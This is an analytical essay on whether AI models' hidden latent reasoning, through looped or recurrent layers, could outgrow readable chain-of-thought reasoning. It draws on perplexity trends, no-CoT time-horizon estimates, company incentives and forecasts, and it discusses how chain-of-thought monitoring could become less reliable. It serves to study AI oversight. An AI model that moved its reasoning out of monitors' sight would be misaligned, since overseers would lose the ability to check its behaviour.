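Both OpenAI and draganover conclude that architecture can improve what a model can do without a chain of thought, beyond the effect of perplexity. But general improvement seems to matter a great deal by itself. Responding to the report about Astra, Pachocki said that chain-of-thought monitoring was already becoming less reliable for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes.

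A paper on no-CoT time horizons found that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. (The paper shares an author with *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*) If that relationship held over a wider range, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, since $2^{\log 2 / \log 1.3} \approx 6.2$. A model with a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's could then do considerably more hidden reasoning than GPT-4 could.

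Looping will probably have a smaller effect, for two reasons. First, the post says that the experiments with open models had several confounders and that the researchers aren't very confident in the figure. Deeper models also tend to be larger and newer, so it's hard to isolate the effect of depth. Second, a repeated layer is usually worth less than a new one. If running the layers twice is equivalent to having 1.38 times as many, as Schwethelm's team estimated from prediction error, the same calculation gives a horizon about 2.3 times as long instead of six times.

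### How much progress came from written reasoning?

OpenAI's perplexity figures also give a rough idea of how much of its models' ability comes from reasoning in text. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable over that period, so nearly all of the progress must have come from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki lists as one limitation of perplexity that a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

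The flat period may partly reflect how OpenAI measured perplexity. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this change. If the new tokens cover more text on average, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that its evaluation dataset is small.

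Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides a separate estimate from open models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among open reasoning models with the same base perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as the open-model frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. About half of recent progress in these models therefore came from something other than better prediction. That half includes other post-training as well as improvements in written reasoning, so it is an upper limit on how much written reasoning contributed. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed models.

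Pretraining has since become more important again. The perplexity of OpenAI's models began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. If lower perplexity improves what models can do without a chain of thought, their hidden reasoning ability should now be growing faster than it did between 2023 and 2025. That wouldn't necessarily make written reasoning less valuable, because a model that does more in each forward pass can also do more with each token it writes.

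### What companies' choices say about capability

GLM-5.4 adds hidden computation to a model that still reasons in text, and so does Astra if the report is right. Astral Codex Ten explains this as a tradeoff. With a fixed amount of computation, a model that uses more on each token can write fewer tokens, so a company looks for the best balance between the quality of each token and the number of them. It should add loops until another loop would improve answers less than using the same computation to write more tokens.

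On this reading, a model with two loops is evidence that a second pass was worth the extra compute, but not that a hundredth would be. That supports a modest form of the serial depth argument, that models benefit from more depth per token. It gives little support to the stronger claim that latent reasoning will replace text, and even less to the case for continuous thoughts, which neither model is known to use.

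Adoption may also have little to do with better reasoning. Hashim notes that looping gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. A company short of memory might choose it even if a larger model without looping would reason better at the same compute. Raschka reports, for example, that Nanbeige4.2-3B's developers used looping to increase its capacity without adding parameters.

Companies may likewise keep text for reasons other than capability. Pachocki says OpenAI has used chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models, because it can show how a model's behaviour generalises to situations outside its training. A written chain also helps developers debug, since they can look for the step where an answer went wrong. Business customers may want a similar record when a model acts on their behalf.

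OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined how monitoring changes as models become larger or reason for longer. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the company's earlier findings, a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation to answer. A company that values monitoring might accept the extra computation, and its use of long written chains would then be weak evidence about whether they are the most efficient way to reason.

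Companies also face pressure from other researchers. Korbak and colleagues urged developers to preserve readable reasoning, and Hashim reports that some safety researchers think no company should move away from it at all. A company that did so openly would risk its reputation as well as its ability to monitor its models.

Developers also have more experience with reasoning in text. OpenAI's chief scientist writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that in mid-2023 the company saw the first results that convinced it that it could scale reasoning models. Developers have therefore spent three years improving training methods, reward systems and software for reasoning in tokens. A latent method might be better in principle and still lose to such a mature alternative.

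It is hard to tell how much these motives have limited looping at OpenAI. If The Information is right that the company restricted the technique to keep the chain of thought readable, Astra's low depth doesn't show that more loops would have been wasteful. But the developers of Nanbeige and Loopie also settled on two passes, because further passes brought too little benefit for the compute they used. Those diminishing returns are enough to explain low loop counts in models of that size, but it is unknown whether they would also explain them at Astra's scale.

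Companies' motive to keep reasoning in text could also weaken. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. If written reasoning becomes less informative, companies will have less reason to keep it and will choose more on the basis of which method performs better.

### Could companies raise the number of loops later?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Pachocki's statement describes only Astra's current setting. A looped model could have an adjustable number of loops, and OpenAI could be keeping that number low now but easily raise it later. He asked whether OpenAI could readily deploy Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether it would then perform correspondingly better. He also asked whether the architecture makes it natural to increase depth greatly in a future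 training run.

To make an ordinary transformer deeper, a developer has to add layers, which require more compute throughout training. A developer of a looped model can save compute by training it with few loops and hope that it learns to use more later, as Huginn did. For this reason, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* considers it much more likely that someone will build a looped model with 10,000 consecutive hidden operations than an ordinary transformer with that many.

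The case against a rapid increase in the number of loops is that later loops have usually added little, and some models became worse when they ran for more loops than in training. More loops would also make every token slower and more expensive to generate, so a company would add them only if the answers improved enough to justify the delay and expense.

However, most of these results come from models that apply the same number of loops to every token. Extra loops might help more if a model used them only on difficult steps. According to Inc. Russia, Z.ai is studying a version that uses more loops on harder problems. The company also says its next model will be much larger and that it plans to increase parameters and computational depth together. These are only plans, but they suggest that Z.ai doesn't regard two passes through 28 layers as the limit.

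The best evidence would be a graph of Astra's accuracy against its number of loops, with and without a chain of thought. If accuracy levelled off after three or four loops, Greenblatt's dial would do little to increase capability. If it kept rising, cost and company policy would be the main limits on the number of loops.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts about text and latent reasoning depend heavily on what counts as reasoning in text. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in his post *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* As *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes it, a model relies primarily on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through a format made mostly of words or pieces of words. The words must make sense to at least some human readers, but they don't have to describe the model's reasoning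 faithfully.

This test allows a lot of hidden reasoning. Roger estimates that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so the model could loop 250 times before each token and still pass. By the same count, a model that applies 240 layers per token would use about 1,000 operations, or one-hundredth of the limit. A prediction that early transformative AI will mainly use text, in Roger's sense, could therefore be true even if that AI looped far more than any company's models are known to.

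Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks such a limit is far too high. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to restrict much of what a circuit can compute. He argues that a model which emits a word only after hundreds of steps would not really be reasoning in text. The estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the no-CoT horizon also suggests that the limit would have to be low, if the estimate is roughly right.

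*AI 2027* made a more specific forecast, in which its fictional company adopts neuralese recurrence in March 2027. Astra's reported design doesn't fulfil it, because a looped model of that kind returns to text after every few passes through its layers.

Better training methods or continual learning could still bring the field closer to that forecast. Mint reports that Pachocki expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027. Most of the known obstacles to long latent chains are training problems, so such advances could reduce them, but they could equally improve reasoning in text. In continual learning, a model keeps learning after deployment. A comment on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* predicts that this will lead developers to give models a memory of vectors that each new step updates. The chain of hidden computation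 could then grow with the length of the text instead of stopping at a fixed number of loops.
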